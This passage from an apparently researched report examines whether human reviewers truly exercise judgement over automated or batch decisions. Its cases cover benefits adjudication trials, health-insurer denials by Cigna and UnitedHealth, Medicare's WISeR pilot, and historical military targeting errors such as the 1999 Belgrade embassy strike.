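Parents with larger losses can claim more, but these claims are processed slowly. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of them completes about 300 a month and needs to reach at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify the scheme's steps and deadlines. The state's liability may also grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), a set of questions to the government, the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti cite a court ruling published on 25 November that holds the state liable for harm to a victim's children.

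The benefits system is still in place. More than six million households depend on it, and it will pay out about €22 billion in 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

### A trial of AI-drafted questions

Benefits offices are now trying language models to help staff carry out checks, whereas the Dutch model chose whom to check. Benefits decisions have plenty of room for improvement. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that 44 per cent of refusals of food stamps, the main US food benefit, are incorrect.

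A randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance office tested an AI tool that helps adjudicators write follow-up questions. Adjudicators send these to a worker and an employer who disagree about why a job ended, before deciding whether the worker qualifies. The tool does not recommend a decision. It first suggests topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator picks some or adds others, and the tool drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

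The claims data could not leave the agency's computers, so the researchers used Llama-3 8B, a model small enough to run on them. They trained it on 46,000 examples from the agency's most experienced adjudicators, after a larger model had tidied the examples' wording.

The agency chose eight adjudicators, partly for their interest and availability. They worked on 200 old claims that none of them had handled before, all involving workers who had quit. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator used the tool every other week. This produced 788 drafts. Six of the agency's quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

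| Measure | Result with the tool, compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds shorter, which chance could easily explain |
| Questions per follow-up | 4.3 instead of 3.8 |
| Share of claims with a follow-up | 87% in both conditions |
| Reviewers' preference | No clear difference in 750 comparisons |

Adjudicators finished some easy claims faster, but on complex ones, editing the draft used up the time they had saved. Only half of the eight thought the tool saved time, but all of them called it useful, so an agency that relied only on their opinions would probably have bought it.

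The trial can't show whether the tool makes decisions more accurate. The claims were old, so nobody sent the questions, received answers or made a new decision. The reviewers only chose which set of questions they would rather send.

In 54 per cent of comparisons, evaluators preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the agency's original questions, and in 31 per cent they preferred the originals. Magesh and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement, but there were only 90 comparisons, too few to rule out chance by the usual standard. Evaluators also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. Those adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time or taken more care because researchers were watching. If the agency had compared the tool only with its past work, it would have credited the tool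 with an improvement that people achieved without it.

The evidence on differences between adjudicators is more encouraging but thin. Two adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed. Reviewers rated these adjudicators' drafts well below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This would matter to claimants, whose benefits shouldn't depend on who handles their case. But the finding concerns only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers. An office full of new staff would be a better test.

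### Whether officials kept their own reasons

The Colorado adjudicators could still reason for themselves. They saw the whole claim, chose the topics and left the tool's draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's own. In real use, an adjudicator would then decide based on the worker's and employer's replies, and could cite them as reasons.

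Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of automation bias, but the trial was not a hard test of it, because the adjudicators had no backlog and the researchers planted no errors. A draft can also influence a decision through what it leaves out. If it includes no question about unsafe working conditions and the adjudicator doesn't think to ask, the worker may never get to explain that those conditions were the reason for quitting.

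Another kind of tool answers questions about the rules. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for caseworkers. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, though they tended to use it less over time. According to Nava, which built the chatbot, 125 caseworkers in the trial were shown AI answers while dealing with hypothetical questions from clients. The chatbot cites its sources, so a caseworker can read the rule and rely on that instead of the answer.

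This is the strongest result for accuracy, but it is about advice. Caseworkers of this kind often work for charities. They help clients find their way through a dozen or more programmes (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in social services*). A client who gets wrong advice may miss out on a benefit, but the caseworker has no power to refuse that benefit.

Ohio officials who do have that power use a similar tool. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) reports that adjudicators there use generative AI to search a 470-page policy manual, and that state officials credit it with cutting research time. The time saved does not show whether the adjudicators found the right rule. Nevada has gone further and brought AI into unemployment appeals, where claimants seek to have a first decision corrected. A column in The Nevada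 Independent accuses the state of choosing speed over accuracy.

Neither the Colorado trial nor the Los Angeles evaluation describes asking staff to defend a real decision in their own words without looking at the AI's text. Officials who can do this have their own reasons for the decision, even if AI helped them find those reasons.

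## Health insurance claim reviews

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The requirement should ensure that somebody with medical training has a reason for every refusal. But a doctor's signature on a refusal doesn't prove that the doctor had a reason for it, and insurers found ways to collect signatures quickly without machine learning.

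### A nurse's screen and a doctor's signature

Insurers review care before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a facility, or after the bill arrives. Each time, they check whether the care is medically necessary under written criteria. In the older routine that ProPublica describes, a nurse screened the claim and then a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's payroll, reviewed it. Regulators expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

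The criteria leave room for judgement. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. A man recovering from a broken hip might qualify if he lives alone up three flights of stairs, but not if he lives with his daughter and a therapist can visit.

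Several parties share responsibility for the result. The treating doctor recommends the care, the insurer or Medicare writes the criteria, and the reviewer applies them to one patient. After a refusal, the treating doctor can blame the insurer and the reviewer can cite the criteria. The insurer can say that it only refused to pay, and that the patient was free to have the treatment anyway.

At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews care after a hospital stay, approving care is easier than refusing it. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care on their own but can't refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. A refusal therefore takes two people, so a coordinator's carelessness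 alone can't cause one.

Full reviews are also expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, paid many smaller claims. The expense protected patients from wrong refusals, but it also led Cigna to pay for some unnecessary tests.

### Cigna's matching rule

Cigna hired Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, in 2010 to help find savings. Muney's team listed tests and procedures together with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept them. The company called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It works like this:

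1. A doctor's office sends a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. A computer checks whether the list accepts that procedure for that diagnosis.
3. If it does, Cigna can pay automatically.
4. If it doesn't, the computer puts the claim in a batch for a medical director.
5. The medical director signs the whole batch electronically, and the patients receive letters saying that their treatment was not medically necessary.

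The rule doesn't learn from data, and a clerk with a printed table could apply it. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum saw internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas reading each file for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February.

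Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. But former Cigna doctors confirmed that the figures counted refusals, and Muney said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

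One of Cigna's own presentations makes its explanation hard to accept in full. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file, so PxDx could hardly have made payment easier for that test. Staff estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

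The people who approved that change effectively decided thousands of future claims, but the refusal letters carried the names of medical directors. This case combines nominal review with misplaced blame. It also resembles what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, because a doctor's signature made a spending decision look like a medical judgement about one patient.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these letters after a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5 per cent to appeal a PxDx refusal.

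Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they say it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026), published in January, still listed the case.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. naviHealth has used it since July 2019 for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that nH Predict compares each patient with a database of about six million others.

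nH Predict estimates the number of days a patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, the amount of therapy, the patient's likely progress and the chance of a return to hospital. It also estimates how much help the patient will need afterwards and reports where similar patients went next. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators use this information to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help choose when to next check whether the stay is still necessary. At that check, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either extends the stay or refers the case to a medical director. UnitedHealth says that the medical director then applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

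Even if that is accurate, the forecast can influence refusals. Suppose two patients are equally unwell, but nH Predict forecasts an 18-day stay for one and a 25-day stay for the other, and the coordinator schedules each check two days before the forecast ends. The first patient could lose coverage on day 16, a week before the other patient's check. The medical director may never see either forecast. The Dutch risk model similarly determined whose benefits officials checked, even though caseworkers couldn't see the scores.

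The more serious allegation concerns pressure on staff. The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter, a critic of the industry, writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so the goal makes sense only as an average over many patients. Under an average, one patient can stay longer than forecast only if others leave earlier, whereas Medicare's test depends on what each patient needs. If managers enforced the goal as described, they created a default effect even among staff who didn't trust the software.

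Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a US Senate investigation published in October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the allegation, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with its software, so the increase can't be attributed to the forecasts alone. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, which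 also provide care after a hospital stay. If refusals rose equally there, something other than nH Predict must have caused the increase.

### The case against UnitedHealth

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023. Potter reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

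In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The court will therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more care or the forecasts were accurate.

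The case is continuing on the remaining claims, and in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on the design of nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. The company must also produce its internal AI review board's documents on the tool, but not the source code or the underlying data. These documents could show whether the 1 per cent goal affected patients' stays.

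No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change because the court asked both sides in September to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). The court also let UnitedHealth add a defence that limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator, which matters because the plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

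### Refusals that nobody appeals

The lawsuit alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Potter identifies this as the source of the common claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. If both of the lawsuit's numbers are right, appeals reversed fewer than two refusals in every thousand, and the numbers don't show how many of the others were wrong.

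Better data exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals reversed about 9.3 per cent of all refusals, or roughly 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. How many refusals could have been reversed depends on what would have happened to those:

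| Share of unappealed refusals that an appeal would have reversed | Total reversible refusals | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 million | 9% |
| 20% | 1.11 million | 27% |
| 80.7%, as in actual appeals | 3.31 million | 81% |
| All | 4.01 million | 98% |

The 2024 figures are consistent with every row. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the third row too high. But the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80 per cent of appealed refusals every year. If most of the additional appeals had been weak, the success rate should have fallen noticeably. So the first row is almost certainly too low, although other changes over those years could have hidden a decline in the success rate.

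A reversal also doesn't prove the reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. Appeals succeed less often in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorization for far fewer services. In 2022, 28.7 per cent of first-level appeals there succeeded.

Even so, the insurers themselves reversed most of the refusals that people challenged, six years in a row. They knew about these cases and kept issuing similar refusals. The US Social Security Administration did much the same when it lost in court and changed nothing for other claimants. Regulators couldn't easily step in, because they didn't collect figures by type of service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is testing more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans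 in 2027.

Refusal rates can mislead because insurers handle different numbers of requests per member. In the same data, UnitedHealth refused 12.8 per cent of requests, the highest share among the large insurers, while Elevance refused 4.2 per cent, the lowest. But UnitedHealth handled only 1.0 request per member, compared with 3.0 at Elevance, so both issued about 13 refusals per 100 members. Humana also issued about 13, and Centene issued about 36.

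### Laws on who decides

A federal rule that took effect for 2024 coverage bars Medicare Advantage insurers from using stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they can't end a patient's post-hospital care based only on a predicted length of stay. A second rule, finalised in 2024, requires insurers to answer standard requests within seven days instead of 14, starting in January 2026. They must also publish how many requests they approve, refuse, and approve after an appeal.

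The first year of data shows no clear improvement. The refusal rate rose from 6.4 per cent in 2023 to 7.7 per cent in 2024, and the success rate of appeals barely changed. But this isn't a fair test of the rules, because some insurers stopped requiring approval for certain services. If they mainly dropped services that they nearly always approved, the refusal rate would rise even if they refused no more patients than before.

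California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can use AI in their reviews, but the tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on group data.

Requiring a clinician to decide isn't enough, since Cigna's doctors signed every PxDx refusal. The part of California's law about the patient's own history is more promising, because a regulator can check it against what the reviewer opened and for how long. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who merely approved PxDx's output would struggle to meet the state's existing standards. State laws may do less for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides many state rules there and overrode most of the claims in the Lokken case.

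### Medicare's WISeR trial

In January 2026 CMS began a trial called WISeR in traditional Medicare. In six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington), over a dozen services, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators, now require approval in advance. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every refusal. Each company uses its own algorithm. *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that neither CMS nor the head of Humata, one of the companies, would tell Bloomberg Government how Humata's algorithm works.

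CMS has reasons to try this. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and an earlier trial of prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance rides saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. KFF reports that the trial met its requirements, including maintaining access and quality, and that CMS extended it nationwide.

The main difference is how CMS pays the reviewers. It usually pays Medicare's contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A company with a 10 per cent share would earn $1,000 for refusing a $10,000 procedure if the refusal held, and nothing for approving it. Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, so the company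 would still earn at least $900. It would lose the payment if the patient won an appeal, but in 2022 appeals reversed fewer than 2 per cent of prior authorization refusals in traditional Medicare.

The early results are poor, though they show more about delays than about wrong decisions. CMS says companies should answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson reports that by 6 February the New Jersey company, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters at all when CMS wrote to it on 27 February. Both companies blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals have an interest in opposing the trial, but CMS's own letters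 confirm serious delays.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The refusals weren't necessarily wrong, because CMS chose services it suspected of waste and doctors were still learning what to submit. But CMS told Virtix that its pattern of refusals raised questions. In Ohio, Innovaccer's software wasn't ready, so the company told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until it was. That default favored patients, whereas Robodebt created debts when information was missing.

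CMS noticed these problems within weeks and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay, a much faster response than Australia's to Robodebt. The letters, which the public learned of only in October through EFF's lawsuit, don't show whether anyone went without necessary care. The savings may also be modest in the first year, according to a KFF analysis republished as InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Most of the spending on the chosen services goes on skin substitutes for wounds, whose cost has risen mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't lower.

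In May the Government Accountability Office concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies, and that CMS should have sent the plan to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services it could add.

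## Target lists before machine learning

A target list is a maintained list of people or places proposed or approved for attack. People whose home is on one usually don't know it and can't point out a wrong address, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses care can appeal, even if few do. Corrections to a target list have to come from inside the procedure, so armed forces built reviews around their lists long before they had AI-assisted systems such as Maven. The reviewers mostly asked whether a target was lawful and worth attacking. They often assumed that it was correctly identified in the file, and some of the worst errors got through for that reason.

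### From nomination to assessment

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases.

| Phase | What happens | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits, and decides who may approve targets | Joint force commander |
| Development | A unit studies a possible target, builds a file on it and nominates it, and intelligence staff validate it | Nominating unit and intelligence staff |
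| Capabilities analysis | Planners compare the weapons and other means that could produce the desired effect | Planning staff |
| Decision | The commander approves a ranked list and assigns forces | Commander or an authorised deputy |
| Execution | A unit plans the mission in detail and attacks | The unit and its commander |
| Assessment | Analysts work out what the attack achieved | Intelligence and operations staff |

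A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as embassies and hospitals. Most targets are supposed to go through the whole cycle in advance. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff have to do the same work much faster, usually within the current day's operations.

Responsibility is clear on paper, because every phase has an owner and the commander is in charge of them all. But several people could each stop a strike, so when nobody does, each can blame the others, as in the two-signature office in Naumov and Tao's theorem.

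Assessment after a strike should reveal mistakes. Smith (2025), in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, explains that analysts compare data from before and after a strike to judge its physical and functional effects. This comparison can show that a bomb destroyed a building more easily than it can show that the building was the right target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, describes a 230-page military manual of target standards, which warns that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

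### Counting trucks in Laos

From late 1967 the US Air Force used a system called Igloo White to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked:

1. Aircraft dropped sensors along the roads in strings of five or six. The network had about 20,000 of them, and most detected sound or vibrations in the ground.
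2. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand.
3. Two IBM computers matched each signal to a sensor's position, and analysts worked out where a convoy was heading and how fast.
4. Strike aircraft, sometimes only five minutes away, bombed the zone where the trucks should be.
5. The Air Force added up the trucks that crews reported destroyed or damaged.

Staff at the centre did not see the trucks themselves. They relied on sensors, which wind, thunder and frogs also set off. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to cause false alarms.

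The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 the next season and 20,000 the season after that. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that the latest total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. They said most officials discounted the claims by about 30 per cent, which would reduce 20,000 trucks to 14,000. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would leave 5,000. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the history of targeting, recounts that airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" when daytime flights failed to find the wrecks.

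The Air Force tried to check its claims by filming attacks from the AC-130 gunship, which received credit for more trucks than any other aircraft. But fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and analysts could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. Not every hit would have destroyed a truck, either. The sceptics had no good measurement of their own, since the 75 per cent discount was arbitrary. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed. Mark said this did not prove the claims, but it makes them less absurd than they looked in 1971.

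The number of trucks mattered less than the supplies that got through. For the 1970–71 season, the Air Force first estimated that 11.7 per cent of the 60,158 tons entering Laos had got through, or about 7,000 tons. General William Momyer, who had earlier commanded the air force running the campaign, later put the share at about a quarter, or about 15,000 tons. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks that had come down the trail undetected. An Air Force analyst told the commanding general that the sensors had covered only the known roads that vehicles could use.

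More signals from those roads could not have revealed the others. During the rains of 1971, staff had also stopped replacing sensors where recorded traffic was declining, although they kept enough to notice a sudden increase. The system fits the missing feedback pattern even though it produced a great deal of data. But at Khe Sanh, a besieged base in South Vietnam, the sensors tracked enemy troops so well that even the Marines, who had opposed the wider project, praised them.

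### One error, five checks

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. CIA director George Tenet described the error to a House committee in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

A CIA officer had the target agency's street address but needed coordinates for the bomber. None of the officer's three maps marked the agency's building or showed the embassy's new location, so the officer estimated the position with a navigation technique that soldiers use to locate distant objects approximately. The estimated position was that of the embassy, about 300 metres from the right building according to Tenet and 440 according to Artificial Bureaucracy.

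| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Database search for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby | Every database that listed the embassy had it at its old address, four miles away |
| Satellite images | The building had no visible flag, seal or other clear marking |
| Three meetings at the CIA | Nobody asked how the officer had found the location |
| Review by the military's European Command and Joint Staff | Reviewers compared the file with a database entry that rested on the same mistake |
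| Approval by senior officers | They did not normally question a target's location |

Jon Lindsay, who served in the Kosovo war as a Navy intelligence officer, calls this circular reporting. Each new document seemed to confirm the location but only repeated it. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a wrong location one time in five. If they check it independently, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same database, all three will miss it 20 per cent of the time, yet the file will carry three approvals either way. In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), Lindsay argues more generally that military performance depends on how people use technology as well as on the technology itself.

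One intelligence officer, who was not involved with the target and had heard of it by chance, remembered that the agency was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to tell them. That evening he found supporting evidence, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the bombing was set for that night and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The officers there understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target, and no senior manager heard of his doubts in time.

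Other people in the government knew where the embassy was, and a 1997 report gave its correct address, but nobody entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that staff built the databases to catalogue targets and paid little attention to places they didn't intend to bomb. He also said that maintaining them was unrewarding work and often the first thing managers cut. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet had already made better databases a priority in a secret document issued two months before the bombing.

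Tenet and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, each publicly accepted responsibility, but the penalties went to people below them. An internal board reviewed the staff whom the inspector general had named, according to the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). In April 2000 the agency conceded that people at all levels were to blame, but it fired only one person, a mid-level employee (Swan, 2000, *CIA-Embassy*). The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reports that six others, including a senior official and four managers, received punishments ranging from an oral warning to a letter of reprimand. It also reports that Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts.

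A CIA officer later sued. According to Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, his lawyers say the agency "falsely blamed" mid- and lower-ranking staff, and he claims his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with people who knew Belgrade. Still, the CIA identified and punished individuals within a year, far sooner than Australia did after Robodebt. But by Dennis Thompson's tests, Tenet was more responsible than the penalties reflect, because he knew such errors were likely.

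Some of the remedies addressed the right problems. Agencies began to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and Hamre proposed that each target file state how the target was located, so that a reviewer could spot a weak method. According to Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*, the CIA, which had selected only this target in the war, withdrew from targeting.

### The case for precision

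In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) also defended the system. NATO had attacked more than 900 targets with over 24,000 bombs and missiles, and he counted 30 cases of unintended damage. In ten of these, the weapon hit the right target but also killed civilians, as when a passenger train reached a railway bridge just before the bomb hit. The embassy bombing was the only known case in which staff had located a legitimate target in the wrong building. Hamre said that fifty years earlier, air forces couldn't tell an embassy from a military target, and could only warn everyone and go ahead with the attack.

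His figures were probably too low. Human Rights Watch later counted 90 incidents in which civilians died, with about 500 deaths in total. Mistakes like the one in Belgrade are also easier to notice when the bombs hit an embassy. If the same technique had led bombers to the wrong warehouse, officials might have recorded the strike as a success. Still, 90 incidents is about one for every 270 bombs and missiles, in a campaign that lasted 78 days and struck targets inside a capital city. Precision and review did spare civilians, and the remaining errors were increasingly mistakes about what was in the building.

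### Fast strikes in Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested the system at higher speed. Iraq's leaders moved often, so a tip about where one was sleeping might be useless by morning. The military argues that a quick strike can catch a commander who would otherwise escape and go on directing the war. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how a team at the air operations centre still estimated the risk to civilians before each such strike and then looked for a way to reduce it, for example by choosing a different weapon.

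Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. Artificial Bureaucracy reports that none of the strikes killed its intended target. Garlasco left the Pentagon for Human Rights Watch two weeks after the invasion and went to Iraq, where he stood in the crater of a strike he had targeted.

Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for all 50 failures. If each strike had had even a 6 per cent chance of success, all 50 would have failed less than one time in twenty. In an investigation published that December, Human Rights Watch blamed the way the military located people. The bombs went exactly where their crews aimed them, but staff had relied heavily on intercepted satellite phone calls, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, which in a city can hold dozens of homes.

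The estimate of civilian harm could not correct this. Planners weighed the likely deaths of bystanders against the value of killing a leader, but if the leader was almost never there, the strikes had almost none of that value. Artificial Bureaucracy blames the speed of the process, which is only partly convincing. More time might have let staff look for a second source, or give up on a strike when they found none, but it would not have made the phones more accurate.

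### British and American shifts

One comparison from the same war bears on speed. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the US Air Force, a former senior duty officer in the operations centre, studied how it handled urgent targets. Royal Air Force officers led some of the shifts. Fyfe's study, as Artificial Bureaucracy summarises it, found that American leaders tended to press ahead, while the British re-examined the risks and benefits before approving a strike. On several occasions a British officer kept the operation from moving too quickly. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant civilian damage.

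This is limited evidence because nobody assigned targets to the shifts at random. The British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so their record may reflect the rules, the officers' temperament or easier cases. Serious incidents are also rare. If a campaign had six and British officers handled a quarter of the strikes, there would be an 18 per cent chance that none fell on a British shift even if both nations were equally careful. The comparison also leaves out the drawbacks of caution, such as targets that escaped or troops who waited longer for help.

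It does offer an example of review that was more than nominal. The British officers had the authority to delay a strike, and they used it. In Belgrade, the target had passed through five checks without anyone reconsidering it.

### Lists of people

A building stays in one place, where somebody can inspect it, but a file on a person has to establish who he is, what he has done and where he is now. Lindsay later studied special operations targeting in Iraq and found that files became harder to question as they grew. Staff had more ways to add material about a target than to test it, and they became reluctant to ask whether a man on the list might not be an enemy, because producing targets was how they took part in the hunt.

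In Afghanistan, the US-led coalition kept a Joint Prioritized Effects List of people to kill or capture. It had held about 2,000 names, according to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Units nominated people, and officers reviewed the evidence before adding a name. A Senate committee's staff reported in August 2009 that the military had added about 50 drug traffickers with links to the insurgency, and that adding one required two verifiable human sources and substantial further evidence. That was a real standard for listing someone, but it did not establish that the person later killed or captured was the person listed.

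In September 2010 American aircraft attacked an election convoy in Takhar province and killed ten people. The military said it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban leader. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network investigated and concluded that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a well-known former commander who was campaigning openly for a relative. Analysts had tracked a phone and decided that the two men were the same person. A researcher later interviewed the real Amin in Pakistan, but American officials stood by their identification. People in the district could have told the analysts who Amanullah was, just as some American officials could have told the CIA where the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was before the United States bombed it in 1999.

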